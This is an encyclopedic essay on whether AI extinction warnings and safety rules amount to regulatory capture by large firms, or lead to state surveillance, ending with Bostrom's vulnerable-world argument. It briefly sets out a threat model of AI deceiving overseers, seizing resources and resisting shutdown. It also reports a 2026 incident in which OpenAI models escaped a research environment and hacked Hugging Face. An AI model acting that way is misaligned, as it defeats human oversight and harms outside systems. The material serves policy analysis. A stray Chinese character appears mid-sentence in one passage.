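# Concentration of AI power in states and large firms: the regulatory-capture and surveillance argument

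## What regulatory capture is and how the argument reached AI

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry's influence leads rules or regulators to serve the industry instead of the public. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, trucking and airlines. Since 2023 it has also been part of the argument over artificial intelligence (AI). Critics from the free-market right, the open-source software community and critical scholarship argue that warnings of AI catastrophe help governments and a few large firms take control of the technology. Many who give those warnings reply that advanced AI itself concentrates economic, political or military power in a few people, firms or states, and that well-made rules can limit this. Both sides talk about capture but often mean different things by it.

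The theory goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for themselves and that it works primarily for their benefit. He listed four things an industry might want from the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has: subsidies, limits on new rivals, measures against substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers), and price-fixing. An industry with political influence will usually prefer limits on new rivals to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. Voters rarely stop this, because each of them loses little from any one rule, while the firms have a great deal at stake.

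Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in a market, so the biggest firms do not get all the benefits of regulation. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest got 3.8 percent. The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

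The economist Ernesto Dal Bó defined regulatory capture in two ways in a 2006 review, which Dickinson (2026) quotes in *Law Proofing the Future*. Broadly, it is the process through which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. Narrowly, it is how regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that should control them. The broad definition covers nearly all successful lobbying, good or bad, so it is of little use for deciding whether anything has gone wrong.

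### What counts as proof

Stigler thought one could read the purpose of a law off its effects: find out who gains, and you know whom the law was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that inference. Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They define capture as regulation that moves, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

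- give an account of the public interest that others could challenge and refute;
- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
- show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, and pushed effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This is a high bar, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are more common. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to American broadcasters. The refusal benefited existing stations by limiting competition, and for decades scholars treated it as a textbook case of capture. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter report that, on closer examination, the record shows no sign of improper pressure from the stations, and that every major group, from listeners to radio manufacturers, had wanted the same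 decision.

Evidence of motive is also not enough to show capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the new railroad commission, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to come round to the railroads' view, and is no evidence that the commission did.

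A rule can also favour large firms as a side effect of achieving its purpose. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug approval. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, and big companies can afford it more easily than small ones. The rule may therefore reduce competition even if it protects patients. This loss of competition is a reason to design such rules carefully, but it does not show that drug companies shaped the rule against the public interest.

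The first part of the test is probably the hardest to apply to AI. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one could take the public interest from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, but that works badly when the dispute is over which statutes to pass. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, asked what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but there was less agreement on the other goals, which included innovation, privacy, competitiveness and fairness. Two people who disagree about those goals can agree on who lobbied for a law and still disagree about whether anyone captured it.

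Definitions also vary in strictness. Wei and colleagues require that industry influence produce a policy outcome against the public interest, but do not separately require intent. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* uses "corporate capture" for the process by which regulation and public bodies come to act for corporations rather than people. Counts of cases under different definitions are therefore not comparable.

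A rule can be worth keeping even when capture is proven. Moss and Carpenter express this algebraically. Suppose a rule brings benefits *B* at a cost *K*, and capture causes a further loss *C*. Let η be the minimum net benefit that makes a policy worth having. The rule is still worth keeping if *C* ≤ *B* − *K* − η, and the sensible response is then to repair it. If *C* exceeds that limit, the public would do better to scrap or replace the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that *C* is below the limit for most captured regulation.

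### Entry barriers and weak rules

Most of Stigler's examples concern what can be called entry-barrier capture, where an industry's influence produces rules that burden new or small rivals more than established firms. The standard case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines. Stigler observed in 1971 that the board had not allowed a single new trunk airline (a carrier on the main long-distance routes) since its creation in 1938. In 1975 a Justice Department official told a Senate subcommittee that regulators like the board had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they supervised. Carpenter and Moss think this case comes closer than any other in America to meeting their test, but they find the proof that airlines deliberately caused the policy "elusive".

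In weak-rule capture, by contrast, an industry uses its influence to prevent, delay or dilute rules that would benefit the public. Carpenter and Moss, who call this "corrosive capture", point to two federal bank regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. In the 1990s and early 2000s, these agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the federally chartered lenders they supervised. Lenders could benefit from escaping these laws without keeping rivals out. Carpenter and Moss present this as plausible capture but do not claim to have proved it. Inferring capture from weak rules requires as much caution as inferring it from entry barriers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, commentators called the offshore drilling regulator a rubber stamp for BP, but a later study found that voters and elected legislators had also pushed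 the agency to favor the industry.

The difference matters because the two kinds of capture require opposite evidence. Lobbying for a strict licence is some evidence of entry-barrier capture, while lobbying against it is some evidence of weak-rule capture. If a critic counts both as signs of capture without saying which kind, no company's behaviour could count against the charge.

A single law can involve both weak-rule capture and an entry barrier, which is one reason people confuse them. Dickinson describes how California legislators rushed to pass the state's 2018 consumer privacy act to head off a stricter ballot initiative, and how lobbyists supplied language that softened it. That looks like weak-rule capture. The law also imposed compliance costs that large technology firms could absorb more easily than small ones, which looks like an entry barrier. Yet Dickinson, who opposes most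 technology-specific legislation, grants that the act expanded users' rights and that all this could have happened without anyone acting in bad faith. Dickinson worries that the conditions for capture are stronger in AI because the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

Moss and Carpenter judge that pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but it describes the technology industry as remarkably unlikely, in recent decades, to lobby for regulatory barriers against competitors. It warns instead that other groups, such as licensed professions that want a human member to review AI work, would use a central regulator. Wei and colleagues found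 that most commentators on AI use "capture" to mean only entry barriers, whereas most of the experts they interviewed in early 2024 worried about weak regulation or none. Most of those experts also did not believe that industry had captured American AI policy at that time.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The better argument against AI safety rules borrows from Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared that he would get rid of them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers support them because the closures remove their legal competition for a day. The two groups can support the same law without meeting or liking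 each other. Critics of AI safety rules rarely say that everyone who fears catastrophe is lying, and this argument does not require them to.

The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to support a rule, and the bootleggers put money into politics. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), added that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough on their own to secure regulation, and that the bootleggers care more about a rule's details than its principle. For example, they want a ban on Sunday sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking would be disastrous for their business.

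Yandle's favourite case from the 1970s shows how much such a detail can matter. Under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, every new coal-fired power plant had to install costly scrubbers, devices that take sulphur out of smoke, whether or not it burned high-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner western coal. An emissions limit that let each plant choose how to meet it would have served the environmental aim without favouring eastern mines.

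The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the theory to AI, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI firms as the bootleggers. It grants that many of the advocates are sincere, but claims that the rules such a coalition produces tend to raise costs for small firms and newcomers regardless.

The theory can show how an honest campaign might end up serving someone's profits, but not that the campaigners are wrong, because the harm done by drink does not depend on who sells the whisky. It also needs evidence about the particular rule. A bootlegger would like a licence that every developer must buy, but would be much less attracted to a rule that applies only above a threshold of revenue, cost or computing power that small developers never reach.

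### How the argument reached AI

In the AI case, the Baptists warn of existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Developers are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. They train these systems but cannot yet reliably check what aims the training has produced. People who take the risk seriously fear that a system with the wrong aims and enough ability could deceive its overseers, gain control of resources and resist shutdown, or that someone could use such a system to make weapons capable of killing billions. Nobody could undo a mistake like that, so they want safeguards in place before anyone builds the system.

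The possible bootleggers are few, because frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are expensive to make. Training one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which the developer must pay for before the model earns anything. It also takes large amounts of data, some of which developers have to license or produce themselves, and engineers and researchers who can run training at this scale, for whom firms compete hard. Developers need enough capital to cover all of this, with no assurance that the finished model will beat its rivals. R Street names OpenAI and Anthropic as the dominant firms, alongside Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. But it also reports that the technical lead has moved among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. R Street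 argues that this competition is why the leaders might want the state to protect them. That may be right, but a motive alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test.

The public argument began in the spring of 2023. On 16 May Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Developers would need its permission before training or releasing a model above that level, and could lose their licence if they broke safety standards. He also said the rules should not slow down small startups or open-source projects.

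Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the whole world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, engineers and researchers signed it, including Altman and the heads of two other leading laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

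Accusations followed at once. An essay in The Nation, a left-wing American magazine, called the talk of extinction a marketing strategy that would let the industry dictate the terms of regulation and protect established firms. It argued that Altman's licensing plan would reserve AI development for companies rich enough to invest in safety. It also asked why, if AI was so dangerous, Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned AI law. The licensing plan suggests an attempt to keep competitors out, while the threat to leave Europe suggests an attempt to weaken a rule. A company could do both, supporting rules it expects to meet easily and resisting the rest. But Congress had passed no licensing law, so critics could point to a proposal and a motive, but not yet to a resulting change in policy.

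Similar charges came from people with very different politics and with interests of their own. Wei and colleagues list the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its co-founder Marc Andreessen; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; and Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They question the sincerity of some of these accusations, because a licence could have hurt the accusers' businesses. Such suspicion isn't proof, whether it is about the accusers or Altman.

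Since then, the parties have disagreed on four questions: who has shaped AI policy and in which direction, whether safety rules keep smaller rivals out, whether a company's interest in a warning discredits the warning, and what governments have done with the power over AI they already have.

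## The case that extinction warnings serve large AI firms

Two groups of critics hold that talk of human extinction works to the advantage of large AI companies. One group wants fewer rules for AI and the other wants stricter ones, but both draw on some or all of the following argument:

1. Warnings that AI could kill everyone create demand for costly rules.
2. The firms that give the warnings can bear the cost of those rules more easily than their rivals.
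3. The same firms help to write the rules.
4. The resulting rules hold rivals back, so the warnings entrench the firms that gave them.

Like Yandle's theory, the argument holds even if the warnings are true and the people giving them are sincere. That makes it easier to defend than a charge of regulatory capture, which would have to meet Carpenter and Moss's test. It also makes the conclusion less damaging, because someone who accepts all four steps could still want the rules if the danger is real and the rules reduce it.

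### Where the argument could fail

Warnings about AI have so far produced no rules in the US Congress. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for oversight of frontier AI. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that there were no new laws eleven weeks after the essay. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes American legislation as largely stalled, though that could change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses.

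The R Street Institute counts more than 1,500 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in a year, and California passed a law on frontier models, SB 53, in 2025. R Street attributes much of this activity to worries about AI safety, but it uses that term for everything from job losses to extinction, so its count can't show how many of the bills were influenced by extinction warnings.

The claim about costs is stronger. Suppose a rule requires every developer to pay for an audit costing $10 million a year. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. The audit would cost less than 0.02 percent of that, but 20 percent of the revenue of a startup earning $50 million. The large firm's advantage disappears if the rule exempts the startup. Amodei told critics on X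 that month that Anthropic tries to propose rules with such exemptions, and gave SB 53's cut-off as $500 million. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but readers can check the threshold in the statute.

Whether a company can comply with a rule also depends on how it releases its models, not only on its revenue. A developer that has released an open-weight model cannot recall it or monitor how people use it, so a rule requiring either would end open-weight release for rich and poor businesses alike.

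There is good evidence that the firms try to write the rules. In October 2026 someone gave the press a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces an explanation from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino wrote that policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's proposals would look like as a bill, so the company drafted one and shared it with a few congressional offices. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulation by July. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the federal government's role. However, this step of the argument fails if legislators discard a company's draft or rewrite it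 against the company's wishes, and Congress has not yet acted on Anthropic's.

The last step fails if a rule slows the leading firms more than their followers. Amodei says Anthropic wants pacing, the deliberate slowing of the most capable models, to limit the very best models but not those catching up. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, thinks small developers could not afford the plan. Settling such a dispute requires comparing what happens under the rule with what would have happened without it. Frontier models cost so much to train that few firms would make them even without a law, so the law may have had no effect even if only a handful of firms lead the market after it passes.

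The argument also leaves out what a rule costs the firm that asks for it. A rule serves a leading firm only if the profit it gains from weakened competitors exceeds what it loses to compliance and delay. A requirement to file documents costs little, so even a modest gain would be enough. But a rule that makes the leader hold back its best model for months while others close the gap may cost it an enormous amount and increase its competitors' profits at its expense. The case for entrenchment is therefore more plausible for paperwork that everyone must complete than for rules that stop the leaders from training or selling.

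### The market version

Marc Andreessen made the best-known market version of this argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used Yandle's idea of Baptists and bootleggers, in which the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money in a government-protected cartel, safe from startups and open-source software. He argued that big companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can, as long as the state does not shield them from competition, and that open-source AI should spread freely.

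Andreessen has a more fundamental objection to AI rules than regulatory capture. In a manifesto he published later that year, he wrote, "We believe everything good is downstream of growth." Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), who quote this line in *The Stories We Govern By*, read the manifesto as treating entrepreneurs and technologists as the people who move society forward, and regulators and sceptics as obstacles. Someone who believes this would oppose most AI rules even if every large company hated them.

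In the autumn of 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. That same autumn, LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI, an outcome he considered a catastrophe in itself. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would place vast power in "entrenched companies". Adam Thierer, an analyst at R Street, brings to the debate an older argument from his *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), that inventors should not, as a rule, need official approval before they try something new.

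R Street describes the mechanism in more detail than Andreessen does. Advocates meet lawmakers repeatedly and shape how they understand the problem, which is easier when most lawmakers barely know the technology. Companies then supply the technical expertise. A well-informed company can get the legal category of "developer" defined so that the costs fall on firms outside the coalition, or can secure subsidies and loan guarantees for itself. Established firms have already paid to organise politically, while people who have yet to start a company have nobody lobbying for them.

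R Street also says that some AI firms join the political process defensively, because they expect harsh legislation and want to make it less costly. R Street treats this as another reason for capture, but it differs from the rest of the argument because a firm that softens a rule also softens it for its competitors. If the softened rule serves the public worse, the result is weak-rule capture, which more deregulation would not fix.

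R Street instead prefers private governance, in which insurers, voluntary standards bodies and competing certifiers set the rules and lose business if their assurances prove worthless. It offers credit-rating agencies as a model, but those agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. R Street also points to the Partnership on AI, a standard-setting body that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped to found. Large firms can influence private rule-makers too, and may do so more easily when they fund them.

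After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his administration took up the market version of the argument. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*; its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that he was deeply afraid of where AI was heading. Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state rules. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, saw this as an escalation of frustration that had been building for months.

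The argument resurfaced in August 2026, when Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* identifies Baker as chief investment officer of Atreides Management. Baker said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. He took this as evidence of a plan under which Anthropic and the US government would decide who could use the most powerful AI. Anthropic's head of communications called the story "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks noted that Amodei had not addressed it himself. Baker later wrote that many people found it believable because it fitted Amodei's public messaging.

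The remark would prove little even if Amodei had made it. A founder who expects to beat everyone does not need the state's help, and might want rules because the prospect alarms him. In the more useful part of the exchange, Baker offered a choice between regulation that concentrates AI in the hands of a few companies and politicians, and no such regulation, which lets AI spread. Amodei rejected the choice. He argued that fair institutions can take power away from individuals, as courts do when they protect people whom a mob would not. He said that whether regulation does this depends on what it contains.

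Sacks answered that an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices known for long waits. He argued that models would queue for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. He considered frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". His point about China is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture. If the queue would hold back American AI as a whole, it would hold back Anthropic too, and Sacks would need to show that Anthropic's gain over its American rivals outweighs that loss.

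Kahn answers Sacks with the example of restaurants. San Francisco regulates them closely and still has more than 3,000, and most people would rather have food safety rules than not. The example shows that regulation does not always reduce a market to a few large firms. It is less useful for frontier AI, where entering the business costs thousands of times more and there are already few competitors.

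Others have made the same case more generally. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that stricter rules would probably "entrench Anthropic while systematically undermining its competitors". In *Intelligence wants to be free*, Catalini expects government approval without clear technical guidelines to become a way of picking winners and to give the laboratories someone else to blame when a model goes wrong. These arguments lead to similar recommendations for fewer rules and for open models that anyone can use without permission.

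### The critical-scholarship version

Scholars who study the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and the surveillance of workers, have their own account of capture, which began with the industry's influence over research rather than with extinction warnings. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI Now Institute, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the advances of the previous decade came mostly from giving existing methods more data and compute, and that a few technology companies controlled both. University researchers who wanted to keep up came to depend on those companies, which gained influence over what the field studied and who felt free to criticise them. This capture of a science is connected to the capture of regulators that Stigler described, because a legislator who wants independent advice about AI has to find experts whom the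 industry does not fund.

*Artificial Power* (2025), a report by the New York research group AI Now Institute on how the AI industry gains and keeps its power, cites Whittaker's article. One chapter examines narratives that help the industry, including talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments". It says the term reduces many separate technical questions to one future that sounds imminent and inevitable, which suits the companies that claim to be building AGI. If AGI is about to cure cancer or end the world, questions about who owns the data centres or how a welfare office uses an algorithm look petty.

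The claim in AI Now's 2025 report that AI had no profitable uses, and none on the horizon, is out of date. In August 2026, Kahn relayed reports that Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in a single quarter, with positive adjusted operating income. This undermines the suggestion that talk of powerful AI is mostly marketing. It doesn't weaken AI Now's claim about who holds the power, because a company with that much revenue has more influence than one that depends on hype.

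Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, attribute the talk of extinction to ideology. In a 2024 article they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their view, these movements share a hope of vastly improving or expanding humanity, which Gebru and Torres trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the movements have made building AGI seem an unquestioned goal, and that AGI's builders use the language of safety to escape accountability. Researchers should instead build systems for defined tasks, they say, because nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose.

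The engineering point does not depend on the history. An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true, and the bundle includes both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to prevent it. If warning about AGI and promoting it are both signs of the same ideology, the label cannot explain why some of its supposed adherents lobby for a law that others fight.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, look at technical safety work instead of warnings. Both are affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, which does safety research. Companies present privacy tools, measures against bias, model evaluations and alignment techniques as answers to public concerns. Yew and Judge argue that these also have an "ulterior function" as "mechanisms of legal influence". One of their examples is federated learning, which trains a model on data spread over many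 devices without collecting it in one place. A company that uses it might argue that a privacy law written for data collectors does not apply to it. Similarly, a developer that runs its own safety tests can tell legislators that they need not require any. But such tests can also help regulators, because it is easier to require a test that already exists.

The sharpest version of this criticism comes from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts with the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Scientists had linked smoking to disease, and the executives decided to ask for more research instead of disputing the findings outright. Other industries copied them. In March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube were still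 using the method in court, arguing that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are doing something new by playing up a future danger, which makes present harms look small and makes the companies look like the only ones able to control what they have built. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe.

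Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, Musk and some other executives signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, a broad law that dealt with documented problems such as discrimination. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the one-sentence statement on extinction, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the act.

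Several details fit this account poorly. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the call for a moratorium. Kayser-Bril says official lists of AI risks in earlier years never mentioned the collapse of society, but the White House's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* discussed the fear of machines beyond human control, and advised that this fear should have little effect on current policy. In the case of the AI Act, talk of larger dangers came with more regulation. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. Negotiators added some in 2023, with heavier ones for models posing "systemic risk", and kept the rules on uses such as hiring and credit.

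Kayser-Bril also said in April 2026 that the executives rely more on *Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts. That claim became harder to make in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. The incident was very far from extinction, but it is a documented case of AI systems escaping the limits their developer had set.

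Critics on this side want stricter rules on what AI does now. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) go furthest. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, they argue that corporate lobbying has made growth and innovation the priorities of AI policy, including the EU's AI Act. They call for democratic control of the technology and an explicitly anti-capitalist policy.

### Whether both versions can be right

The two versions contradict each other on the mechanism. Andreessen and Sacks believe that fear of AI brings too much regulation, while Kayser-Bril believes it helps companies avoid regulation. A warning cannot cause a legislature to both pass and drop the same rule, so the critics would need to say which they expect before they look at what happened.

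Fear of extinction might lead to tests for frontier models, which Sacks opposes, while taking up time legislators would have spent on hiring software or deepfakes, which worries AlgorithmWatch. This argument is consistent, but it needs evidence that one kind of rule displaces the other, and the AI Act contains both kinds. Survey experiments have also found that reading about existential risk does not make people less concerned about present harms, though legislators have to divide limited time among issues and survey respondents do not.

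AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, in August 2024. AI Now took the agreements as a sign that officials had agreed to regulate "in lockstep with and led by industry-centered expertise". California's legislature was then considering SB 1047, which would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers, and large parts of the industry fought it. The industry seems to accept oversight as long as it is voluntary, though this describes some companies better than others. OpenAI opposed the bill, even though its chief executive had asked the Senate for licensing a year earlier. Anthropic was, in Amodei's word, "ambivalent" about it, and later supported SB 53.

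SB 1047 is also hard to explain under the market version. If strict safety rules protect the leading firms, OpenAI should have welcomed a bill that applied only to the most expensive models. It may have judged that the bill would cost it more than it could gain from weaker competition. If so, *c* was greater than *g*, and the law would not have served OpenAI.

Fear of losing the AI race to China has probably done more to hold regulation back than fear of extinction. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must dismantle safety oversight to avoid losing the race to its rival. AI Now likewise argues that companies use the race with China to win subsidies and escape scrutiny. Here fear does work against rules, as the critical version says, and Sacks appeals to it when he argues against an AI agency. People who warn of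 extinction usually draw the opposite conclusion from the race, and want both countries to slow down.

Oldenburg and Papyshev help distinguish the camps in this debate by comparing texts from three of them. The existential-risk text is a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments stop it. Andreessen's manifesto represents the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The核 critical scholars are represented by the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much people can change it. They conclude that all three texts treat the future as settled unless the world adopts the camp's own remedy. MIRI wants a global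 "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants the people a technology affects to have the right to refuse it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev use only three texts to represent three movements, which is a small sample, and they leave open how such ideas reach policymakers. Their choice of MIRI is still useful because neither version of the capture argument fits it. MIRI complains that the laboratories don't take the problem seriously, and it wants governments to be able to halt their work. A halt would deprive the large AI firms of their main business. The argument that warnings serve large firms therefore applies, at most, to warnings that come with a proposal the firms can accept.

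One can also accept part of each version. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Noah objects to the companies helping to write the rules, but does not challenge their warnings. This suggests keeping the rules and changing who drafts them, a remedy that neither Andreessen nor AlgorithmWatch puts first.

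### Lobbying by those who reject the warnings

Companies that dismiss talk of extinction also lobby and have their own interests. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reports that Andreessen hired lobbyists while his firm held a large portfolio of AI investments, that IBM had around ten full-time AI lobbyists, and that Meta, another opponent of regulation, had about thirty. IBM and Meta both offer open-weight models, so rules on such models would directly affect their business.

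Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Silicon Valley firms put more than $100 million into new political committees to promote AI ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. It cites this alongside a *Politico* finding that Anthropic had spent $910,000 on lobbying. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the first is election money from many firms and the second is one company's lobbying bill, but they make it hard to argue that only the people who warn about AI are trying to buy influence.

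*The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against current attempts at regulation. It cites one AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. Such spending could lead to regulatory capture that keeps rules weak, but as with the lobbying for rules, evidence of money and motive shows only that companies tried to influence regulation.

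## The case that preventing AI catastrophe leads to surveillance and state control

Any rule meant to prevent AI catastrophe needs an enforcer. If the fear is that a person or company might build or misuse a system that kills millions, the enforcer must find out what people are doing with powerful computers and be able to stop them. Some critics think that this power could do more harm than the AI would. Their objection does not depend on lobbying or profit, so it would stand even if every AI company opposed every rule.

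### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some technologies could make such power necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

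Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the students it shut out would wonder why, and some would work it out. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. In a population of 7.7 billion, that is over 7,700 people.

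The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

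- states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent acts that almost everyone condemns;
- no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake;
- people and states have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

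He then considers four responses. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing a few dangerous technologies could buy time. Changing people's motives would hardly help against a weapon that one person could use alone. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. That leaves "preventive policing" to stop individuals, and global governance to stop states from racing, striking first or neglecting to police their own citizens. He gives AI as an example of a dangerous race, in which a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless.

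To show what thorough policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to computers. If the software detects suspicious activity, an officer watches the feed and can call the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

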